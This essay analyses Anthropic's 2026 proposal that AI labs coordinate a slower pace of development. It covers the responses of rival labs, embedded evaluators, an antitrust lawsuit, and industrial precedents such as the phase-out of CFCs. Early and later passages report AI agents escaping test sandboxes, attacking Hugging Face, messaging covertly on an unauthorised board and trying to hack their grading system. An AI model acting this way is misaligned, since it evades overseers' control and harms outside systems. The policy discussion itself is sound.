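Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed another letter, urging both companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Despite this joint appeal, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had turned down, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

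Staff who are hard to replace can have a lot of power when they threaten to leave. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees said they might quit unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He returned within days. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* made no such threat, and they were a small minority of lab staff, since OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people.

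## The 2026 attempt to agree on a slower pace

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to break into the system that was grading them. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and stopped work on its next Astra model. In November, Anthropic also held back its next model.

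Each company made these decisions alone. In between, on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that the labs slow down together. His proposal is the most direct test so far of whether a few contenders can agree. It came from one of the leading labs when the others were already alarmed, so if a small group can't agree in those conditions, having fewer labs doesn't make agreement much easier.

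### The three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

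He proposed that labs keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm they had. He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them, he wrote, would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

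The plan has three steps.

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives a team of outsiders lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's. They check whether the lab follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Banks sometimes have government supervisors in their offices for similar reasons.
- **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
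- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

A lab can admit evaluators without its rivals' consent, and Anthropic committed to doing so at once. Limits on progress, however, need an agreement between labs. In Holland & Knight's example, the developer of a model that can break into software by itself at a certain success rate would have to pass agreed safety checks before developing it further. Amodei also suggested limiting the computing power labs use for training and their use of AI to improve AI.

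*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, had already proposed a scheme of this kind, in which one developer's model failing a test for dangerous capabilities leads that developer and the others to pause certain work. Under such a rule, the July attack might have led every lab to pause similar work. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, which left each company to decide what to do.

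Coordination among democracies alone would probably not gain Amodei the "extra year or two" he wanted. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. In a sequel in November he described American labs as rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article. To get the time he wanted, he would need China to join or a longer lead. That helps explain why, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports, he also wants to keep advanced chips from China and stop Chinese labs from copying American models.

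### Nine hours of replies

Three other lab leaders responded on the day the essay appeared. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and at half past twelve Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". By seven in the evening Hassabis had said that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted nine hours from the first statement to the last.

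They promised much less than they said.

| Lab | What its leader said | What the lab pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Labs must slow the growth of capabilities | Embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI | The frontier needs pacing | Embedded evaluators |
| SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind | Right direction, details to settle | Nothing |

Neither pledge was about speed, since a lab could admit evaluators and keep racing. Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Staying private has a financial cost, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to any pace either.

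Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would delay the public's access to AI without slowing the race to develop it. It could also make a pact harder to keep, because labs could hide their progress from each other for longer.

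Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The three labs were therefore talking before Amodei went public, which fits Hassabis's view that leaders who know each other can work things out, though the labs may not have agreed on anything by then.

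### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify with two tests.

Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain kinds of agreement, such as price fixing or an agreement among competitors to limit output, without asking what effect they had. Under the rule of reason, which applies when the restraint is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

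A promise to improve products more slowly resembles a limit on output. Holland & Knight thinks a safety argument would probably not save the promise if a court saw it as a naked restriction, meaning one whose only purpose is to restrict production. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would endanger the public. The labs could answer that they would still compete on price and sell as much of today's service as customers want. Nobody knows whether that would persuade a court to apply the gentler test.

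How easily labs could defend an agreement in court would depend heavily on its wording. Holland & Knight distinguish a joint promise to slow capabilities from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable. Joint safety research is much easier to defend, but it doesn't limit the race.

Amodei anticipated this problem. He wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support, and a footnote mentioned "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". OpenAI's decision not to wait for a waiver makes sense if the labs only share safety methods or if each decides on its own to slow down, but it is much riskier if they agree on a joint limit.

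Existing law gives the labs some protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses for ventures that notify the government. But the act generally excludes agreements that restrict what each member researches separately, as a pacing agreement would.

In December 2024 the antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on how competitors could work together, and they have since asked for suggestions for a replacement, according to the American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges*. Until new guidelines appear, companies have only the statutes and past cases to go by.

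### The class action

The first legal challenge came within a week, on 18 September, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times what customers lost). They claim that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products and that the slowdown made the plaintiffs' subscriptions worth less, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

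The complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It treats Amodei's essay as the offer, his remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. Stan points out that the complaint doesn't accuse the companies of faking their fears about safety.

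American law lets competitors independently make the same choice, so the case depends partly on whether these statements amount to an agreement. SpaceXAI is a defendant even though Musk made no pledge on the day of the essay.

The case shows a conflict between what labs need to do to slow down together and what the law allows. Public statements can reassure each lab that the others would hold back too, but the clearer they are, the more they look like an offer and an acceptance. If lawyers now advise executives to say less, each lab will know less about what its rivals intend.

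SpaceXAI tried to split off the claims against it and take them to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling was procedural, so it doesn't show whether the labs may coordinate their pace.

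The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A law that set the pace would solve the labs' antitrust problem, because they would be obeying it rather than making an agreement among themselves. Other plaintiffs have sued the same four companies and Meta to stop them from developing AI, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

### Washington, Beijing and Meta

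President Trump could have mediated, as Amodei wanted, but he rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Later that month Trump signed the White House accord, which covers controls and audits but not speed. Jensen Huang also disagreed with Amodei. His company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips that might go unsold if the race slowed.

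Meta was not among the four labs that backed Amodei on 12 September, although it ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index that month. A lab in Meta's position could benefit from the added safety of a pause, like the outsiders in Barrett's theory of treaties, and use the time to overtake the labs that paused.

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" and to preserve American dominance. Amodei did propose talks with China, but only as the last step, and he also wanted tighter limits on what China could buy. A Chinese lab could reasonably read his plan as a request to stay behind.

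David Sacks and other critics in Silicon Valley made the opposite complaint, that a slowdown would let adversaries without such scruples catch up. Berkowitz saw no similar moment of doubt among Chinese developers. Sacks's argument and Amodei's both depend on the size of the American lead, which Amodei would use for safety work and Sacks would preserve.

### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic and OpenAI could admit evaluators without an antitrust waiver, and this part of the plan has gone furthest. In October a METR team began receiving employee-like access at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Under the terms reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see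 customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto the findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The labs also choose their own reviewers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises the labs for letting evaluators in but thinks they are not giving the full access they promised.

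A separate METR study shows what an outsider with good access can find. From mid-August to late October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the increase to help from AI. Anthropic had also finished training three unreleased models since July, the last in September or October.

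These figures measure the pace over a whole year, so they don't show whether Anthropic slowed down after 12 September, but they do show how much outsiders had not known. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, as KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

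Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

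McCandlish has a point, but it makes any pact harder, because the rivals who most need to know whether Anthropic is slowing down are the ones it least wants to show its data. An evaluator could solve this by working inside every lab and publishing only whether each one kept to the agreed pace. That would be far easier with four labs than with twenty, but the evaluator would also need a pace to check against, which the labs have not set.

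### Whether anyone slowed down

For the same reason, no release since September has broken an agreement. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that Anthropic and its competitors kept announcing ever more powerful models. By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

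Any slowing came from companies acting alone. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused training for a second time in late September after its agents had again escaped a sandbox. Because an accident caused that pause, it is weak evidence of OpenAI's willingness to hold back for the sake of an agreement.

Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced several voluntary steps. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if necessary. According to Freedom Bunker, the company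 has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it can detect misuse better.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. At Epoch's trend rate, the index rises about 1.6 points in six weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic were only two points apart in September. A leader that waited that long could lose first place. But Anthropic took this step alone, and in Gan's model one lab slowing alone achieves less than a third of what all three achieve by slowing together. It is too early to tell whether rivals will respond.

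Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend it. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training only a month or two apart, so a 90-day wait would last longer than the gap between models, while a 14-day wait would cover part of it. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

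The waiting period is one of five principles he proposes for a federal law. The others are risk assessments, independent testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and safety thresholds that labs must meet before advancing their models. Under his plan, the government could block models it judged unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which may help such a law pass, but Trump could veto it.

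### What a small field made easier

Four leaders could answer each other within a day, and three of their companies had already been talking for weeks. An industry of 50 equal firms could hardly have done that. But shared alarm may have mattered as much as the small number of labs. The same few labs were at the frontier in 2023, when Hassabis refused to sign the call for a pause, but they saw less danger then.

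The labs also had a way to influence each other without an agreement, because they compete for a few hundred researchers and have to care what those researchers think. Amodei says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, which then "become much more interested" in the practice. thezvi suspects that some recruits name the practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. He also objects that a company has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example in this way, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

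OpenAI copied the idea of embedded evaluators from Anthropic in less than three hours. Copying another lab raises fewer antitrust problems than signing a contract with it, and it works for practices that are a small burden compared with the reputation they earn. A lasting slowdown is a much larger burden, and no other lab has yet matched Anthropic's.

The small number of firms didn't help with the remaining obstacles. The Sherman Act applies even to agreements between two competitors. Under the rule of reason, a small field may be a disadvantage, because courts worry more about agreements among firms that control most of a market. A pact that left out the strongest labs would be easier to defend but of little use. The four American companies also couldn't decide anything on behalf of the President or Chinese developers.

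### Restraint and the interests of incumbents

Sacks suspected that the labs wanted rules that would protect them. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's control of its own regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that only big labs can afford the lawyers that frontier rules would require, so they would write the rules and shut others out. He also complained that Amodei talked at length about aligning AI but never mentioned aligning the officials who could switch it off.

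The timing of Amodei's call for everyone to slow down gave critics further grounds for objection. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was leading the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in keeping the current ranking.

Amodei's November proposal partly addresses this. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company seeking protection from regulation would normally ask for the reverse. His waiting period would apply to models that advance the frontier, so it would hold back the leaders and let followers catch up. Testing and audits would cost a newcomer proportionally more than an incumbent. But a company that spends billions on chips to reach the frontier can probably afford them, so these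 rules would add little to the existing barrier.

Other critics find the plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant party. In January Amodei said he would prefer one, but in November he called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That reason would not apply if those states paused too. His remaining reasons would be his belief that AI can be safe and his reluctance to delay its benefits.

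Anthropic's six-week delay partly meets Sacks's challenge, because the company gave up time without a law or a promise from any rival. The delay may not have hurt its market value much. Actualno reports that Anthropic's shares rose 5 percent on the day of the announcement, though a share price can move for many reasons in a single day. The delay is some evidence that Amodei means what he says, but it doesn't address Karpf's objection that an AI company should not be trusted to set the pace even if its chief executive is sincere.

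## Past agreements on hazardous products and how concentrated their industries were

Rivals in other industries considered jointly holding back a dangerous product before AI companies did. The number of producers in those industries ranged from a handful to thousands. The five cases below are the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, lead in petrol, nuclear exports, chemical weapons and made-to-order DNA.

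### The makers of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 1998. They later replaced the cut with a ban. CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80 percent within a decade, according to *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023).

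The chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) industry was concentrated. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, count fewer than half a dozen major producers. In the mid-1970s, the American company DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

For 12 years the producers mostly used their cooperation to resist regulation. They jointly funded research and asked Congress to wait for the results. The United States ended most use of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, while most European governments did not. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers consequently lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market and were left with idle factories and flat prices. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organise producers and users against them, and the proposal failed.

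DuPont changed its position on limiting CFCs in 1986. British scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica the year before, and CFC sales were growing again. DuPont's own scientists calculated that continued growth would deplete ozone in almost every scenario. One of those scientists and the head of the industry's lobbying group also expected a strict American law unless the industry acted first. In September, DuPont said it would be "prudent to limit worldwide emissions of CFCs" and supported a protocol under the United Nations. It added that only cooperation among countries would work, which is unsurprising because it had lost sales to foreign rivals when the United States acted alone.

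DuPont was asking for a limit on CFCs but still opposed a ban. In early March 1988 its chairman said the company did not intend to stop making them. Three weeks later DuPont announced that it would stop, after an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen by as much as 3 percent over parts of the United States and Europe (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*).

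### Whether DuPont did it for the money

Maxwell and Briscoe think profit was a large part of DuPont's reasons. CFCs had become a poor business, and the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Making them would take complicated chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars, which favoured DuPont over smaller rivals. But customers would not pay more for substitutes while CFCs were on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create the market.

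Customers had little reason to oppose a switch to substitutes. Suppose a $500 refrigerator contains $1 worth of CFC. A substitute at ten times the price adds $9, which a buyer would hardly notice, but the supplier's revenue per refrigerator rises tenfold. Maxwell and Briscoe call alliances between environmentalists and companies that stand to gain coalitions of "the green and the greedy".

Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, rejects the popular claim that DuPont already had substitutes ready (*No, ozone regulations were not easy*, Grist, 2011). Chemists knew by the late 1970s which molecules might work, but DuPont concluded that developing any of them would take ten years and stopped the research around 1980. In mid-1986 it gave the EPA the same estimate because it had done no more work. According to Parson, the important advances came from early 1988 onwards, after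 governments had agreed to the 50 percent cut. He also says American producers complained loudly during the negotiations that they had never agreed to anything so strict.

Dugoua tested this account with patents. She tracked 14 molecules that experts considered possible substitutes and compared them with industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Patents mentioning the substitutes rose by about 400 percent after 1987, but a different method of building the comparison group gave 135 percent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The timing matters more here, because firms that had been hiding finished inventions should have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty was signed. Instead, patenting climbed gradually, and the increase was not statistically significant until 1989.

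This is good evidence against a secret breakthrough, but it doesn't contradict Maxwell and Briscoe, who claim only that producers had identified promising chemicals. A company can expect to develop substitutes before its competitors without having one yet. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. raises a better objection in *Lost in ozone again* (2011). He argues that the technical problem was trivial if firms could start in 1986 and have workable substitutes within three years. That is easier to say in hindsight, but the chemists did at least know which chemicals were promising.

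DuPont's gains were also smaller than it had hoped. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress also taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes.

### How the treaty held

Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, and DuPont's change of mind can't explain why. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), Scott Barrett, whose theory of treaty coalitions predicts that large pacts fall apart, credits the treaty's design. Members could not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries that stayed out. From 1990, rich countries also paid poor countries' extra costs of complying, a total of more than $2.5 billion by 2009.

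In the invented seven-lab pact from the discussion of treaties, a lab gained 12 by leaving. A trade ban that reduced its payoff by more than 12 would remove the reason to leave, provided the other six would impose it. Members of the ozone treaty never had to carry out their threat to block trade. In Barrett's account, the threat was credible because they feared that production would move to outsiders, so blocking the trade was in their own interest.

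Barrett attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to its starting conditions as well as its design. He calls those conditions unusually favourable because ozone loss hurt every country, replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to make the replacements.

Dugoua adds that the treaty became stronger in steps. The cut agreed in 1987 was modest but binding, so firms invested in substitutes. This made the next cut cheaper, and governments could then agree to a ban they would probably have refused at the start.

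### What having few producers contributed

The small number of CFC producers helped in several ways. They already reported their output through a trade association, which gave negotiators reliable figures. Within months of the signing, producers from around the world began testing substitutes for toxicity together. This joint effort had 13 founding members, according to Falkner (2005) in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Falkner contrasts the producers with the CFC users, who were too varied a group to coordinate.

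But the industry was about as concentrated when it resisted as when it gave in. In *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone*, Montague put DuPont's share of world production at 20 to 25 percent at the time of its switch, close to its share of capacity a decade earlier. The science, the threat of American law and the prospect of selling something else had changed. The producers also did not agree among themselves to hold back. Falkner describes DuPont as breaking a united front against regulation, and the European firms followed reluctantly.

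### Leaded petrol

DuPont was also one of the main producers of tetraethyl lead, a concentrated industry that behaved very differently. In 1921 chemists at General Motors found that this lead compound stopped engines from knocking. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey founded the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation in 1924 to sell it, and DuPont manufactured it. Multinational Monitor (1990), a magazine critical of big business, notes that the name "Ethyl" avoided any reference to lead.

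Workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning that same year. Ethyl controlled the market, so when it suspended sales in 1925 while a government committee investigated, nearly all sales in the country stopped. Advocates of a small field hope for this kind of pause, but this one lasted about a year. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, Ethyl resumed sales, and for the next four decades most research on the health effects came from a laboratory that the industry funded. With so few producers, no rival had a reason to fund independent research.

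By the 1970s four firms made all the lead additives sold in the United States, and DuPont and Ethyl together had about 70 percent of the market. The Federal Trade Commission accused the four of keeping prices high through practices such as announcing increases in advance, though an appeals court overturned its order in 1984. If the Commission was right, these firms could restrain each other on price, but they did not do the same to limit lead. When the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol, the additive makers sued and lost in 1976.

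The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, but a British producer, Octel, kept selling the additive abroad. The company, later renamed Innospec, pleaded guilty in 2010 to charges that included bribing Indonesian officials to keep buying the additive. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

The main difference from CFCs was who would profit from the replacement. Refiners could get the same performance by processing the oil further or adding other compounds, so most of the money would go to them instead of the additive makers. Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, conclude from several environmental cases that regulation is stable when the few firms it covers gain and many others each pay a little. When a few firms bear the costs and the public shares the benefits thinly, those firms organise against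 the regulation and often undermine it. Having few producers therefore makes it easier for them to act together, whether to support regulation or to oppose it.

### Nuclear exporters

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year seven states that dominated nuclear exports began meeting in London, and their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The seven were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada.

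The seven soon agreed on a list of equipment that they would export only if the buyer accepted international inspections. They included two superpowers with missiles aimed at each other, so this is good evidence that a few rivals can agree on a common rule. They had more trouble agreeing on the most dangerous exports, plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. West Germany had just agreed to sell both kinds to Brazil, and France had buyers for plutonium plants. The guidelines published in 1978 therefore called only for suppliers to "exercise restraint" in such sales. France dropped its sale to Pakistan under American pressure, while West Germany kept its contract with Brazil.

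An exporter that refuses a sale may lose it to another exporter. The group later addressed this for goods with both civil and nuclear uses. A member that refuses a sale tells the others, and they consult it before making the same sale. Labs could use a similar rule if one of them judged a product too dangerous to release.

The group could not stop every country from acquiring nuclear technology. Pakistan enriched uranium with designs the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took from a Dutch plant and parts he bought from private firms, many of them in member countries. His network then supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The group now has 48 members, which gives it wider reach, but each can block a decision, which makes it somewhat slower to act.

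Governments made this agreement, and they can bind their own companies without worrying about antitrust law. Labs can't do either.

### The chemical industry and chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans chemical weapons and lets inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants, because some ingredients of poison gas are also used in civilian products such as inks and pesticides. Several thousand plants are open to inspection, so the industry was far from concentrated.

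Its trade associations nevertheless supported the treaty. They helped governments design the inspections, and companies let officials test them at working plants. Iraq had made poison gas in the 1980s with ingredients from Western suppliers, which embarrassed the industry. The treaty also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't join, and American manufacturers warned the Senate that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the treaty in 1997.

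These companies gave up little by accepting the treaty, since hardly any of them sold weapons. Their main worry was that inspectors would see trade secrets. To address this, the treaty allows managed access, under which a plant may cover equipment or papers if it makes a reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way. A similar rule could suit AI labs, which worry that evaluators will reveal their methods.

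The chemical weapons themselves were concentrated, with the United States and Russia holding more than nine tenths of the stocks that countries eventually declared. The two rivals agreed in 1990 to stop production and destroy most of what they had, before the wider Chemical Weapons Convention was concluded. Members of the convention had destroyed all declared stocks by July 2023, though Syria kept using chlorine as a weapon after it joined.

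### Companies that make DNA to order

Biologists can send a genetic sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post, and somebody might order parts of a dangerous virus this way. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen orders and customers. The consortium estimated that its members had about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The US government was drafting guidelines at the time, but no law required screening.

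This is the closest of the five cases to the AI labs' own pledges, because competing companies wrote the rule and nobody outside checked whether they followed it. Five firms could agree quickly, and screening was a small part of the cost when DNA was expensive. That share grew as DNA got cheaper. If a check costs $5, it is 1 percent of a $500 order but 10 percent of a $50 one, so a supplier that skips it can then charge noticeably less.

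The consortium has grown to a few dozen members, but new suppliers can still stay out, and someone with bad intentions needs only one of them. Members can also miss dangerous orders. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers, some of them members, sent the DNA.

### Comparing the five

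| | Producers | Who pushed for restraint | Replacement | Checks | Threat of law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Fewer than six major ones | Scientists, campaigners, US officials; DuPont from 1986 | Sold by the same firms | Reported output, trade controls | Strong in the US | Almost complete phase-out |
| Leaded petrol | One seller at first, later four in the US | Doctors, scientists, regulators | Mostly sold by others | Simple tests of petrol | Weak until the 1970s | Sales for nearly a century |
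| Nuclear exports | Seven main supplier states | United States and Canada | Reactors without the riskiest plants | International inspectors | None above the states | Tighter exports, with serious leaks |
| Chemical weapons | Two states with most stocks; thousands of civil plants | Governments, with industry support | Not needed by civil firms | Inspections of plants | Treaty written into national law | Declared stocks destroyed, some use since |
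| Made-to-order DNA | Five founders; members had about 80% of capacity | Companies, scientists, officials | Not needed; firms refuse few orders | Each firm checks its own orders | Weak | Large firms screen, some outsiders don't |

Concentration did not guarantee restraint for leaded petrol, and the chemical industry supported a treaty without being concentrated. Concentration may still make restraint more likely, but five cases that also differ in other ways are too few to measure the effect. CFCs had few producers, a profitable replacement, good data and the threat of American law. If any one of these had been missing, the agreement might have failed.

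The choice of cases also favours success. Scholars have written a great deal about the Montreal Protocol because it worked. If five producers once discussed a hazard and failed to agree, there may be no record of it. A fair test would start from a list of all hazardous products with few producers, whether or not an agreement followed.

The threat of law has better statistical support. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, found that firms released fewer toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation rose, which they measured by membership in conservation groups. In their theory, companies restrain themselves voluntarily to keep the public from demanding stricter rules. AI companies may sign pledges partly for the same reason.

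### Where AI differs

A lab that held back a dangerous model would have no safer product to sell in its place. The nearest equivalent is a lab that is unusually good at safety, which could gain from a law holding rivals to the same standard, much as DuPont hoped to gain from its research skill. Critics of Anthropic suspect it of this motive. If they are right, that isn't necessarily bad, since DuPont's self-interest helped the ozone layer.

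But chemists could name molecules that might replace CFCs long before they could make them cheaply, whereas nobody can yet list the methods that would make a much more capable AI safe. A modest binding limit might still draw money into the search for those methods, as the 1987 cut did for CFC substitutes, but it is less certain that they exist.

The reward for going first also differs between CFCs and AI. When DuPont accepted limits, CFCs were an old product with thin margins. A frontier model is a lab's newest product, and whoever builds the next one may gain an advantage in building the one after that. Chemical companies raced too, and DuPont spent over $45 million on CFC substitutes in 1989 alone, according to Falkner. But that race sped up the phase-out because the companies were trying to replace the hazard, whereas labs racing to build more capable models add to it. Leaded petrol is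 a closer parallel in this respect, because its makers would have lost their main product by accepting limits.

New AI labs can also reach the frontier, or come close, faster than newcomers could in most of the older industries. The economist Gary Libecap lists new entry among the factors that make international agreements harder to reach, and it has weakened the DNA companies' voluntary rule. The Montreal Protocol used a trade ban to deal with countries that hadn't joined, but a ban on shipments can't stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model. Advanced chips are easier to withhold because few companies make them.

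The United States already restricts China's access to such chips, but it does so to stay ahead, and a Chinese lab can't escape the restrictions by joining an agreement. In Barrett's account, the trade threat worked partly because poor countries had a say in the treaty and received money for joining. An AI agreement built the same way would have to offer Chinese labs something, perhaps the chips themselves, in return for accepting the same limits and inspections as their American rivals.
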